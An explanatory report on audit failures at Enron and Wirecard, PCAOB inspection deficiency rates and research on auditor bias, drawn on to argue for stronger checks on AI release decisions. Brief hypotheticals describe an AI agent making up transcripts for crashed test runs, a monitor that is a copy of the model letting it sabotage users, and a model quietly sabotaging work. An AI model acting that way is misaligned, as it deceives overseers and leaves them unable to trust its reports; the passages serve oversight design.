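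The trustee accounts were EY's best chance to get independent evidence, because a bank could confirm whether it held the €1.9 billion. For several years, EY relied on confirmations from the trustee and on documents passed on by the trustee or Wirecard. It did not get the balance directly from the bank in Singapore that supposedly held the money. There was an innocent reason to write to the trustee, since the accounts were in its name and banks usually discuss an account only with its holder. But the trustee was working for Wirecard, and EY could have insisted that the trustee authorise the bank to reply.

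Asking the banks directly would have exposed Wirecard. In 2020, the two banks in the Philippines to which a new trustee had supposedly moved the money were finally asked about it. Both said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were false. EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after announcing the problem.

The Philippine banks found that junior employees appeared to have signed some of the false papers, so even a letter sent to the right bank might have brought back a false confirmation if it reached the wrong person. A cruder test would have been to ask the trustee to transfer a few hundred million euros to Wirecard's account in Germany, because forged bank statements would not have been enough to make the transfer.

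### The warnings EY had

EY had warnings about Wirecard before it gave the company's 2016 accounts a clean opinion. A whistleblower made allegations in late summer 2016, and EY's forensic specialists investigated them under the name Project Ring. In the weeks before it signed the accounts, EY pressed the management board for missing evidence. According to BNN Bloomberg, the audit had raised about 20 issues before EY signed, some of which substantially affected the accounts.

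Wambach could not understand how EY could have given an unqualified opinion based on the documents he had read, according to a court ruling reproduced by WPK (2026), the German chamber of auditors. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released* says that his team found no evidence that EY had followed up on its earlier questions.

The same account lists some of the warning signs that the team thought EY had missed. Wirecard had unusually close links to its Asian partners. Its profit margins on the partner business were also high and rising, though it contributed less to that business than to its core business. A company that does less of the work would normally keep less of the fee, and EY could have noticed this oddity without looking at any forged document.

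EY's failure was therefore partly one of judgment, like Andersen's. The bank confirmations were false, but EY also had genuine evidence in the open questions, the odd margins and the absence of cash. If EY had judged that evidence better, it would have had good reason to demand a reply from the bank years earlier.

### Journalists, short sellers and whistleblowers

Outsiders with far less access than the auditors raised the alarm about both companies. In September 2000, Jonathan Weil wrote in a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* about energy traders that recorded expected future profits immediately. Jim Chanos, a short seller, read the article and that November began borrowing Enron shares and selling them, expecting to buy them back at a lower price. He later told Congress that he had read Enron's notes about the partnerships repeatedly but could not work out their effect.

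Powers and colleagues also thought these notes were obscure and failed to convey what was going on. Chanos treated their obscurity as a reason to doubt the accounts. Andersen could have demanded an explanation, but it approved the accounts.

Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, warned the company's chairman about its accounting in August 2001. In October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Fastow's partnerships. No one in senior management or on the board asked Fastow how much he had made from them until after press reports appeared. He had received at least $30 million.

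At Wirecard, the main critic was Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times*, who began questioning the accounts in 2015. A group of short sellers published allegations in 2016. In early 2019, the newspaper used documents from a whistleblower in Wirecard's Singapore office to report on suspected forgery there. When a reporter went to the registered address of one supposed business partner in the Philippines, she found a retired seaman's family home. An auditor could easily make the same kind of visit.

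BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, responded by investigating the critics. In February 2019, it banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists and several short sellers, alleging market manipulation. Prosecutors later dropped the case against the journalists. BaFin's suspicion had some basis, because short sellers profit from bad news and some have spread false rumours. But BaFin could have concentrated on checking whether Wirecard's bank accounts existed, since the critics' motives were little evidence either way. According to DW's *Wirecard probe* (2021), the parliamentary inquiry blamed the finance ministry, which supervises BaFin, as well as the auditors.

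In October 2019, the *Financial Times* reported that many of the partner business's important clients seemed not to exist. Wirecard's supervisory board then hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG's *Bericht über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020) states that KPMG could not establish whether the partner revenue from 2016 to 2018 was real, because it lacked the necessary documents and the partners didn't cooperate. KPMG did not prove fraud, but it refused to accept the revenue as real without evidence, and after that EY could hardly accept another letter from a trustee.

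Short sellers and journalists have an advantage over auditors because they gain from finding a problem and lose nothing if the company dislikes them. But they are a poor substitute for an auditor because nobody has to answer their questions. Dan McCrum of the Financial Times needed five years to expose Wirecard. Outsiders would be even less effective at informing a decision to release an AI model, because they can test the model themselves only once it is on sale. Before that, they would depend almost entirely on a whistleblower.

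### EY's defence and the courts

EY says it was the victim of an elaborate and collusive fraud. That is plausible for the evidence it received, since several people in different countries seem to have supplied matching false documents. But the defence is weaker for evidence EY never asked for, because a conspiracy can't explain why the files contain no shop contracts.

Germany's audit regulator, Apas, opened an investigation after the *Financial Times* reports and later passed an interim assessment to prosecutors, according to NZ Herald. In 2023, it fined EY and several individual auditors, and banned the firm's German arm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients. The ban probably cost EY much more than its €500,000 fine, which was small compared with €1.9 billion.

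Investors have recovered little through the courts so far. Germany lets a court decide questions common to many investor lawsuits in a single model case. In 2025, Bavaria's highest civil court ruled that claims against an auditor over a statutory audit could not be included in such a case under the version of the law that applied (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld that decision in October 2026, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026).

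The ruling is about procedure, so it doesn't clear EY. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that the investors' lawyers welcomed it because they can now try to restart the suspended individual lawsuits. The same court had already decided that a lower court should not have suspended one lender's claim against EY, as the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026) explains. More than six years after the collapse, most investors still don't know whether EY owes them anything.

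The criminal trial of former chief executive Markus Braun and two other managers, which began in Munich in December 2022, is also unfinished. After more than 300 days of hearings, the court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, according to LKZ's *Wirecard* (2026). Braun denies wrongdoing and says that fellow board member Jan Marsalek, now a fugitive, deceived him, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reports. The judges have already said that Braun's claim to be a victim is baseless, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

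Another Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they materially overstated its assets. BTW Media notes that the court didn't need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged or whether the partner business was entirely imaginary. It is safe to say that the money wasn't there, but it is for the criminal court to decide who invented it.

### The two failures in an AI sign-off

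Andersen's main failure was to misjudge true evidence, and EY's was to accept false evidence. Someone approving an AI system could do either.

Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe to release because a monitor catches 99% of its unauthorised actions. The developer ran a real test, reported it accurately, and disclosed that the monitor is a copy of the same model. An approver could still miss that the safeguard resembles an Enron hedge. If the model sabotages its users' work, the monitor may let it, so the protection is likely to fail just when people need it. The approver has to ask what the safeguard depends on, and whether it would still work if the model did what the safeguard is supposed to prevent.

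Now suppose the developer's monitor is sound, but an AI agent ran the tests and, after 2,000 of the 10,000 runs crashed, made up plausible transcripts for the missing runs. An expert could read every transcript, weigh the evidence sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Asking a contractor who manages the developer's logs to vouch for them might repeat EY's mistake with the trustee, especially if the contractor's copy came from the same agent. The reviewer would do better to get the job records directly from the cloud provider and check that each transcript has a matching run.

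Misjudgment and fabricated evidence need different remedies. To guard against misjudgment, the approver needs a knowledgeable critic whom the project team can't overrule, and should hear the critic's objections in person, because Andersen misreported Bass's views in its files. A direct line to the cloud provider wouldn't have stopped an approver from misreading the monitor, just as a reply from a bank wouldn't have changed Andersen's view of the Raptors. To guard against fabricated evidence, someone also has to go outside the developer to check that the records are real, since even a brilliant critic is of limited use without that check.

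An approver often won't know in advance which of the two problems to expect, but EY's 20 issues suggest a precaution that helps with both. Before signing, the approver can ask for a list of every question reviewers raised, showing who closed each one and on what evidence. An important question is still open if the only evidence is management's explanation.

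## How often do signed audit opinions lack enough evidence?

Arthur Andersen and EY became notorious because the accounts they had approved were false. When an auditor signs without enough evidence but the accounts happen to be right, outsiders normally never hear about it. PCAOB inspectors look for such cases by reopening the files of finished audits. In 2025 they concluded that the auditor had lacked enough evidence in 23% of the audits they examined, down from 38% in 2024, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The inspected audits aren't typical of all audits, though, and a former PCAOB lawyer finds the size of the fall hard to believe.

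### From the audit file to a published finding

Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. The inspected firm can't limit or influence which audits are chosen. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors picked 48 based on risk, 12 at random, and four for a team studying particular topics, such as work that firms send to offshore service centers.

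PCAOB inspectors usually examine an audit within seven months of the auditor's report. They review only parts of it, mostly the complex or risky ones. They read the working papers and interview the auditors. If they still see a problem after discussing it with the audit firm, they describe it in a "comment form", and the firm can reply in writing. The firm later receives a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to dispute it with the PCAOB's board. Once the report is final, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review the findings before they become public.

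The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the report. A Part I.A deficiency means that, in the PCAOB's view, the auditor signed an opinion on the accounts or on internal controls without having obtained "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" for it. Part I.B covers other breaches of the standards, such as failing to keep documents, and Part I.C covers breaches of the independence rules.

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives examples of common deficiencies. One audit team tested a control partway through the year but didn't check that it still worked at the end. Another found evidence that contradicted its first assessment of the risks but didn't revise the assessment. Writing to a company's customers to confirm what they owe has been standard practice for 85 years, but some teams neither did this nor recorded why not.

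### The rates

The rates for 2020 to 2024 come from Ho (2025), *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*, and those for 2025 come from Jha. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Their clients make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. Most inspections cover the previous year's accounts.

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
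| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% (an estimate, later 38%) | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The differences between firms are large. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, list the 2025 results for the six biggest:

| Firm | Deficient audits in 2025 | 2025 | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3 of 64 | 5% | 14% | 21% |
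| EY | 3 of 64 | 5% | 28% | 37% |
| PwC | 6 of 64 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| KPMG | 8 of 64 | 13% | 20% | 26% |
| Grant Thornton | 9 of 27 | 33% | 48% | 54% |
| BDO | 10 of 29 | 34% | 60% | 86% |

Together, these six firms had 39 deficient audits out of 312, or 13%. The PCAOB inspected 780 audits in all, and about 30% of the 468 at the other 137 firms were deficient. The worst group in 2025 was non-US firms that don't belong to a global network, at 58%.

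Audits of broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, also did badly. Inspectors found faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). The sample was fairly small, at 103 audits by 61 firms (King & Spalding, *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, 2026), and "faults" may be a broader category than Part I.A deficiencies.

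The trend looks different outside the US. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members each year about their inspections of listed companies' audits. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators had at least one finding in 35% of inspected audits in the 2025 survey, up from 34% in 2024 and 26% in 2022 but below the 47% in 2014. National regulators select audits and define findings differently, so how the percentage changes over time is more informative than its level.

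### Why nobody knows the rate for all audits

Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because they expect trouble, so the 23% rate among inspected audits is a poor estimate of how often audits of US listed companies lack enough evidence.

The audits that the PCAOB picks at random are a better guide. In 2024, staff expected about 19% of these to appear in Part I.A, compared with 37% of those picked for risk. The gap suggests that the headline rates overstate the problem. But in 2023 the figures were 39% and 40%, so an audit picked at random was about as likely to be deficient as one picked for risk. At EY, however, inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies from 2023 to 2025 in 39 of the 139 audits they had picked for risk (28%) and in only 4 of the other 48 (8%).

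The rates could also be too low, because inspectors don't look at everything in the audits they pick. Each year they include some routine areas that they have rarely checked before. They found a deficiency in 10% of those areas in 2024, and in about 15% in 2022 and 2023. An audit that passed inspection may therefore have had a serious fault in a part the inspectors didn't check.

A deficiency rate doesn't measure severity either, as a reader of the accounting news site Going Concern complained in a comment. Five audits with one fault each have a rate of 100%, while a group with 30 faults in one audit and none in the other four has a rate of 20%, despite having six times as many faults.

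### Unsupported is not the same as wrong

An auditor who gathers too little evidence can still reach the right opinion by luck, and well-forged evidence can mislead an auditor who gathers enough. The table shows three invented groups of 100 audits, all with clean opinions. "Wrong" means the accounts contained a material misstatement.

| | Enough evidence, accounts right | Enough evidence, accounts wrong | Too little evidence, accounts right | Too little evidence, accounts wrong | Deficiency rate | Wrong opinions |
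|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless auditors, honest companies | 79 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 1% |
| Careless auditors, dishonest companies | 78 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 12% |
| Careful auditors, skilled forgers | 84 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 5% | 12% |

The careless auditors have the same deficiency rate in both groups, but they give 12 times as many wrong opinions when the companies are dishonest. The careful auditors have a quarter of the deficiencies and give just as many wrong opinions. Knowing only the deficiency rate or only the number of wrong opinions isn't enough to work out the other.

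Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, give some idea of how many opinions were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed at the six biggest firms in 2025 led to a restatement, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). This is about one in 39 of the deficient audits. The share of wrong opinions is a little higher if opinions on internal controls count too. EY had 43 deficient audits from 2023 to 2025. It had to revise a signed opinion in four of them, and in one of those four the company restated its accounts.

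The Center concludes that deficiencies rarely mean the accounts were wrong. That is probably true of the biggest firms, but restatements can't prove it. Inspectors have only the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures. If the auditor never checked whether a warehouse was full, the inspector can see that the check is missing but can't look inside the warehouse. The audit firm does any extra checking, and the PCAOB reviews only some of that work. An inspector with EY's Wirecard file might have noticed that it had no letter from the bank in Singapore, but couldn't have found out that the money didn't exist.

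An unsupported opinion is a failure even if the accounts were correct. Investors pay for a high level of assurance, and an auditor who skips a test at a sound company would presumably have skipped it at an unsound one. Someone who approves an AI system should care about the deficiency rate for the same reason, because they have to decide before anyone knows how the system will behave and can judge only the evidence.

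### Was the fall in 2025 real?

EY had 18 deficient audits out of 64 in 2024 and three out of 64 in 2025. George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, finds this implausible in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), published by Columbia Law School. Kramer puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 6,000 for EY and 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together. (Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did both calculations, and Kramer checked them.)

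These odds rule out chance as the explanation, if inspectors chose similar audits in both years. The PCAOB warns that they may not have, since its mix of audits changes from year to year. Kramer also compares the 2025 result with the earlier trend. If the Big Four's rate had kept falling as it did from 2023 to 2024, it would have reached 14%, or about 36 deficient audits. Inspectors reported 20, so the unexpected part of the fall is about 16 audits, although two years make a weak trend.

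Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. The evidence is circumstantial. All four firms' previous reports had the same date, but the PCAOB dated Deloitte's and KPMG's new ones May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. PwC and EY may have been disputing their drafts in the meantime. The PCAOB's chair and his chief of staff both used to work for EY, and so did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on firms' appeals. The PCAOB has updated at least one other inspection report after an SEC decision. Kramer thinks the board is more likely to have removed the findings, since an appeal to the SEC would normally have left a redacted report on the PCAOB's website. Kramer admits that this explanation is speculation built on speculation, but considers it even more speculative to attribute all of the improvement to better audits at four firms at once.

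The timing of Deloitte's report does not fit this theory well. The report was among the first two, yet Deloitte's rate fell from 14% to 5%, as low as EY's.

A bigger problem is that the improvement was visible before the new board existed. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) reports that George Botic, then the acting chair, said in September 2025 that the six biggest firms' deficiency rates were certain to come down again. A week later EY forecast a rate below 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). The new chair took office in February 2026. EY's forecast meant at most six deficient audits out of 64, and the final number was three. So the new board could have removed only about three of EY's findings, unless the forecast already assumed that EY would win some disputes. Going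 Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* likewise tells suspicious readers to save their theories for next year's reports.

The firms say their audits got better. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, which included more use of AI and more time for the areas that need the most judgment. Richard Jackson, a technology chief at the firm, told CFO Dive that EY had considered its earlier rate unacceptable. The PCAOB's staff gave similar reasons for the smaller improvement in 2024, such as closer supervision, better training and more days with the whole team in one place. The rate also fell from 52% to 18% at the mid-sized US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, which supports this account because these firms have much less political influence than the Big Four.

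The same figures could result from inspectors becoming more lenient with all firms in the US. At foreign members of the global networks, the rate rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, and IFIAR's figure rose too. If new technology had transformed auditing, those foreign firms would probably have improved as well, although the US firms may have spent more.

A third possibility is that firms learned what inspectors look for. Inspectors examine revenue more often than anything else. At EY, they found deficiencies in revenue work in 11 of 45 audits in 2023, 9 of 44 in 2024 and 1 of 42 in 2025. The drop could reflect better auditing of the most important part of the accounts, or it could partly reflect better paperwork. A team that records its reasons more fully will have fewer deficiencies, even if it checks nothing new.

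Most of the fall is probably real, judging mainly by how early Botic and EY announced it, but it is hard to say exactly how much. Jha quotes the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, as saying in October 2026 that the organisation was still working to identify the causes. The best evidence would be the comment forms. If inspectors wrote far fewer of them in 2025, either the audits had improved or the inspectors had become more lenient. If they wrote as many as before, someone must have dropped the findings later. The law keeps these forms confidential, but Kramer points out that a company's audit committee, the directors who deal with the auditor, can ask the audit firm for them.

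### Pressure on the inspectors

Government intervention in the PCAOB makes Kramer's suspicion harder to dismiss. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required staff reductions.

Erica Williams, the PCAOB chair who had pressed firms hardest about their deficiency rates, was forced out in July 2025, while inspections were under way. The PCAOB's fines halved that year to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 cases over audit work in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards. This is weak evidence of leniency, because any change of leadership can delay cases, but inspectors almost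 certainly noticed the change in direction. It began early enough to affect the 2025 inspections, whereas the new board arrived too late to affect them.

Some of the new board's plans would change what the public can learn. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits. A good argument for this is that one fault in a firm's system can spoil hundreds of audits. But the PCAOB cannot legally publish criticisms of a firm's quality control unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. Findings that are now public could move to the private part of the report, and the series of deficiency rates might end.

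Logothetis has also said that inspectors should use firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could free inspectors to examine more audits, and a firm surely knows its clients better than an inspector does. But it would also give the firm some influence over which audits inspectors choose. Random selections would become more important, since they are the only ones a firm can't influence.

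Two other changes would leave fewer people to notice a problem. In June 2026, the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

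### Nobody reopens the file on an AI sign-off

All these figures exist because inspectors with legal powers review signed audits. Without these inspections, investors would know about Enron and Wirecard but would have to guess how often other audits lacked enough evidence. AI safety appears to have no equivalent. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest, but METR examines the developer's claims, as an auditor does. An inspector would examine METR's own file, or the file of the person who approved the release, to check whether the evidence was good enough when they signed.

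So nobody can say whether the share of AI sign-offs that lack enough evidence is 5% or 80%. The lack of a disaster so far doesn't show that approvers had enough evidence, because they may have been lucky. Bad outcomes would also be a poor guide to the rate, because a model that quietly sabotages some of its users' work might never be caught, whereas a company's false accounts usually come to light when it runs out of cash.

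Without waiting for a law, a developer could lock the complete file when someone signs, then have a person outside the release team reopen a few randomly chosen files each year. The PCAOB is shortening auditors' deadline for completing their files from 45 days to 14, partly to leave less opportunity for improper changes. For AI, the deadline should probably be the day of the decision, since nearly all the evidence is already on a computer. The person who reopens the file should also be able to query the original logs, which would be an advantage over PCAOB inspectors, who can't see the audited company's books.

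An internal inspector would be less independent than even the weakened PCAOB, because the developer could end the program after one embarrassing result. Publishing how many files the inspector reopened and how many lacked enough evidence would make it harder to end the program quietly. It might also give the developer a reason to improve, as years of published rates seem to have done for EY.

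## Why do trained auditors drift towards the client's view?

Experiments suggest that trained people can lean towards a client without noticing, partly because they see the client's figure first and partly because they are working for the client. So an auditor who signs without enough evidence probably hasn't taken a bribe. Pressure also comes from inside the audit firm, where supervisors tend to think better of extra checks that find something than of ones that don't.

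### Starting from the client's number

When people estimate a quantity, they tend to start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. Psychologists call this anchoring. Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, tested it on practising auditors. They asked one group whether top managers were committing serious fraud at more than 10 in every 1,000 companies audited by the biggest firms, and another group whether the number was more than 200. Each auditor then estimated the number. The estimates averaged about 17 per 1,000 in the first group and about 43 in the second.

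In a real audit, the anchor is usually the client's unaudited figure. Suppose a company values slow-selling inventory at $10 million, and an auditor who had never seen that figure would have valued it at $7 million. An auditor who starts from $10 million may lower that figure until it seems defensible, and stop at $9 million.

Later experiments have found anchoring in several audit tasks. Audit seniors anchored when they compared a client's figures with their own expectations and when they used a sample to judge a control. Presutti (1995), in *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement*, asked practitioners to estimate the error rate in a whole population. Giving them the previous year's information seemed to weaken the anchor, because they became less confident that the sample's error rate was representative. *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments* (2021) reports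 anchoring among 85 auditors in Switzerland.

Anchoring on the client's figure is often harmless, because most recorded figures are nearly right. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer) cites a review of 160 audit samples in which nearly 60% contained no error and 90% were wrong by 0.5% or less. Anchoring is harmful in the few accounts that are badly wrong, which are the ones investors most need an auditor for.

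Auditors can't avoid drifting towards the client's view just by remembering that the client is biased. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor in a criminal case. Judges who considered the student's demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered a demand for 12 months. Paying people for accuracy doesn't remove the anchoring effect either.

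### Reading a rule to suit the answer

Auditors can also bend the wording of a standard. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, asked experienced auditors whether a client could use an aggressive reporting method, one that flatters its results. The answer depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated".

The researchers varied the accounting rule so that answering "yes" allowed the aggressive method for some auditors and ruled it out for others. For example, one rule might let a company record sales immediately if it can reasonably estimate how many goods customers will return. Another might require it to record a loss from a lawsuit if it can reasonably estimate the loss. A company that wants to look profitable would prefer the auditor to answer "yes" under the first rule and "no" under the second.

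The researchers also varied engagement risk, the danger that a client will cause the auditor trouble such as lawsuits. The auditors allowed the aggressive method when the risk was moderate and required the conservative method when it was high. In both cases, they interpreted "reasonably estimated" in whichever way justified their choice.

This suggests that the threat of liability makes auditors more cautious. But the cautious auditors also seem to have interpreted the rule to fit the answer they preferred. Auditors could easily do the same with an AI developer's promise to have "adequate" safeguards, since "adequate" is at least as vague as "reasonably estimated".

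### Bias from the role alone

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors would favour a hypothetical client. They gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from a Big Four firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

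The effect is modest, at about 0.4 of a standard deviation, or less than half a case out of five. If the role made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, so the result needs replication. But the auditors had good reasons to be careful, since they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its conviction and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". A real client, with staff the auditor knows and fees the firm wants to keep, might have a stronger influence.

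Two further experiments, each with 112 members of the public, tested whether people believed their own biased judgments. Participants played the buyer or seller of a fictional company, or an agent advising one of them. The agents first advised their side and then gave the experimenters a private valuation, with a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation. The panel had valued the company at $14 million. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

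The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. How the researchers paid the agents made no significant difference to the private valuations. In the other experiment, every agent got a fixed $9 and some never met the person they advised, but the bias still appeared. Each experiment had only 56 agents, so the researchers could have missed some effect of pay or personal contact.

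Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, argued that unconscious bias explains more bad audits than corruption does. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction", because professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, replied that Moore and colleagues had paid too little attention to how recent reforms had changed the incentives of auditors and their clients.

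Nelson is right that incentives matter. The agents in the experiments were mostly young adults playing for a few dollars, while an audit partner can lose a career. Hackenbrack and Nelson's auditors also became more conservative when the risk was high. But Andersen's partners had a lot to lose and still approved Enron's accounts. Penalties are also less useful against a bias that people underestimate, because they don't see how much they need to correct for it.

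### Checks that find nothing

An auditor may notice a problem and then drop it. In a 2009 model of professional skepticism, Nelson separated skeptical judgment (recognising that something may be wrong) from skeptical action (doing something about it). Kathy Hurtt's 30-item questionnaire from 2010 measures skepticism as a personal trait, covering characteristics such as a questioning mind and a willingness to suspend judgment. An audit firm could use it to hire more skeptical people, but those hires may still keep quiet if asking questions harms their careers.

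Auditors seem to risk a worse evaluation when they investigate something suspicious and find no misstatement. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016), supervisors evaluated a staff member whose reasoning and work were the same in every version of the case, but whose investigation found a misstatement only in some. Supervisors gave lower ratings when it found nothing. Staff who had consulted their superior first got better ratings, but the outcome still made a difference. Brazel and other colleagues replicated the result in *A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation* (2019).

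This is a general human habit. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey found that people rated the same decision as better thought out when it happened to turn out well, even though those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count.

Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute that supervisors punish fruitless checks. In two experiments with practising auditors, they also found higher ratings for staff who discovered a misstatement, but concluded that supervisors were rewarding the discovery, not penalising staff who found nothing. The disagreement is about how supervisors would rate someone who never investigated. Suppose a supervisor gives 8 out of 10 to someone who investigates and finds a misstatement, and 6 to someone who investigates and finds nothing. The 6 is a penalty only if someone who never investigated would get more than 6.

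Even if Marshall and colleagues are right, junior auditors would still have little reason to investigate warning signs, because doing so always takes extra hours and is unlikely to be rewarded. Brazel told NC State (2021) that "most red flags have innocent explanations," and 26% of the auditors in Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer's experiment had never found a material misstatement.

The obvious solution, rewarding auditors for checks that find nothing, can backfire. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer asked 112 audit seniors to imagine that they had reasonably investigated something earlier in the audit and found nothing. Half read that their supervisor had given them a good evaluation for it, and the other half read that the evaluation was middling. The auditors then examined a company whose sales had grown in line with its industry while other measures, such as its number of customers, had fallen.

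The good evaluation tended to make auditors less skeptical in this second task. They seem to have treated it as luck that wouldn't be repeated, so they avoided taking another risk. The evidence for this explanation is indirect because it comes from a statistical analysis of the auditors' answers. The auditors recognised that the worst warning signs contradicted the client's figures, but were no more likely to act on them. Auditors whose real supervisors had regularly rewarded such checks were more motivated to be skeptical, which suggests that a firm has to reward them consistently.

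The researchers also surveyed 127 audit supervisors. Supervisors were more likely to reward fruitless skepticism if they expected their own bosses to reward them for doing so. Those who were more skeptical by nature, especially those more willing to suspend judgment, were also more likely to reward it, according to NC State.

### What has worked on practising auditors

Arguing against an explanation appears to help. Lisa Koonce found in 1992 that auditors who wrote down why a proposed explanation might be wrong considered it less likely. Emily Griffith and colleagues reported in 2015 that auditors got better at identifying unreasonable estimates after the researchers put them in a more deliberative frame of mind. Both experiments used real auditors, but neither shows that the benefit would last through a busy audit season.

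According to an abstract in *Behavioral Research in Accounting* (1996), auditors found a client's explanation more plausible when it was easy to understand, even if they had already written one of their own. Clarity makes an explanation easier to check, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is true.

Forming an estimate before seeing the client's figure is a sensible precaution against anchoring, because it gives the auditor a different starting point. But it may not reduce the bias that comes from being the client's auditor. In Moore and colleagues' experiment with auditors, half the participants worked out the right accounting before judging the company's version, and this made no significant difference to the results.

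Accountability affects auditors differently depending on whom they answer to. People's judgments tend to move towards the known preferences of whoever will hold them to account. Moore and colleagues cite earlier work showing that auditors who feel accountable to the client are more likely to give a favorable report than those who feel accountable to others in their own firm. According to a summary of research by IFAC, the prospect of an inspection can increase skepticism, unless auditors concentrate on documentation instead.

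### When people check an AI system's work

Research has found some of the same problems in people who check AI output, even though they have no client to please. One danger is automation bias, or trusting machines too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that how strong this bias is and how long it lasts seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

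In the study closest to an auditor's work, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% didn't help. People who were wary of AI caught more errors, though this is a correlation and they also rejected more correct figures.

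Safety reports are probably vulnerable to the second type of error. A reader would notice if a table listed 12 incidents and the text gave 21, but might not notice that the grader had used a narrower definition of "unauthorised action" than the appendix gives.

Expertise helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered questions about skin conditions unaided, then saw an AI system's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

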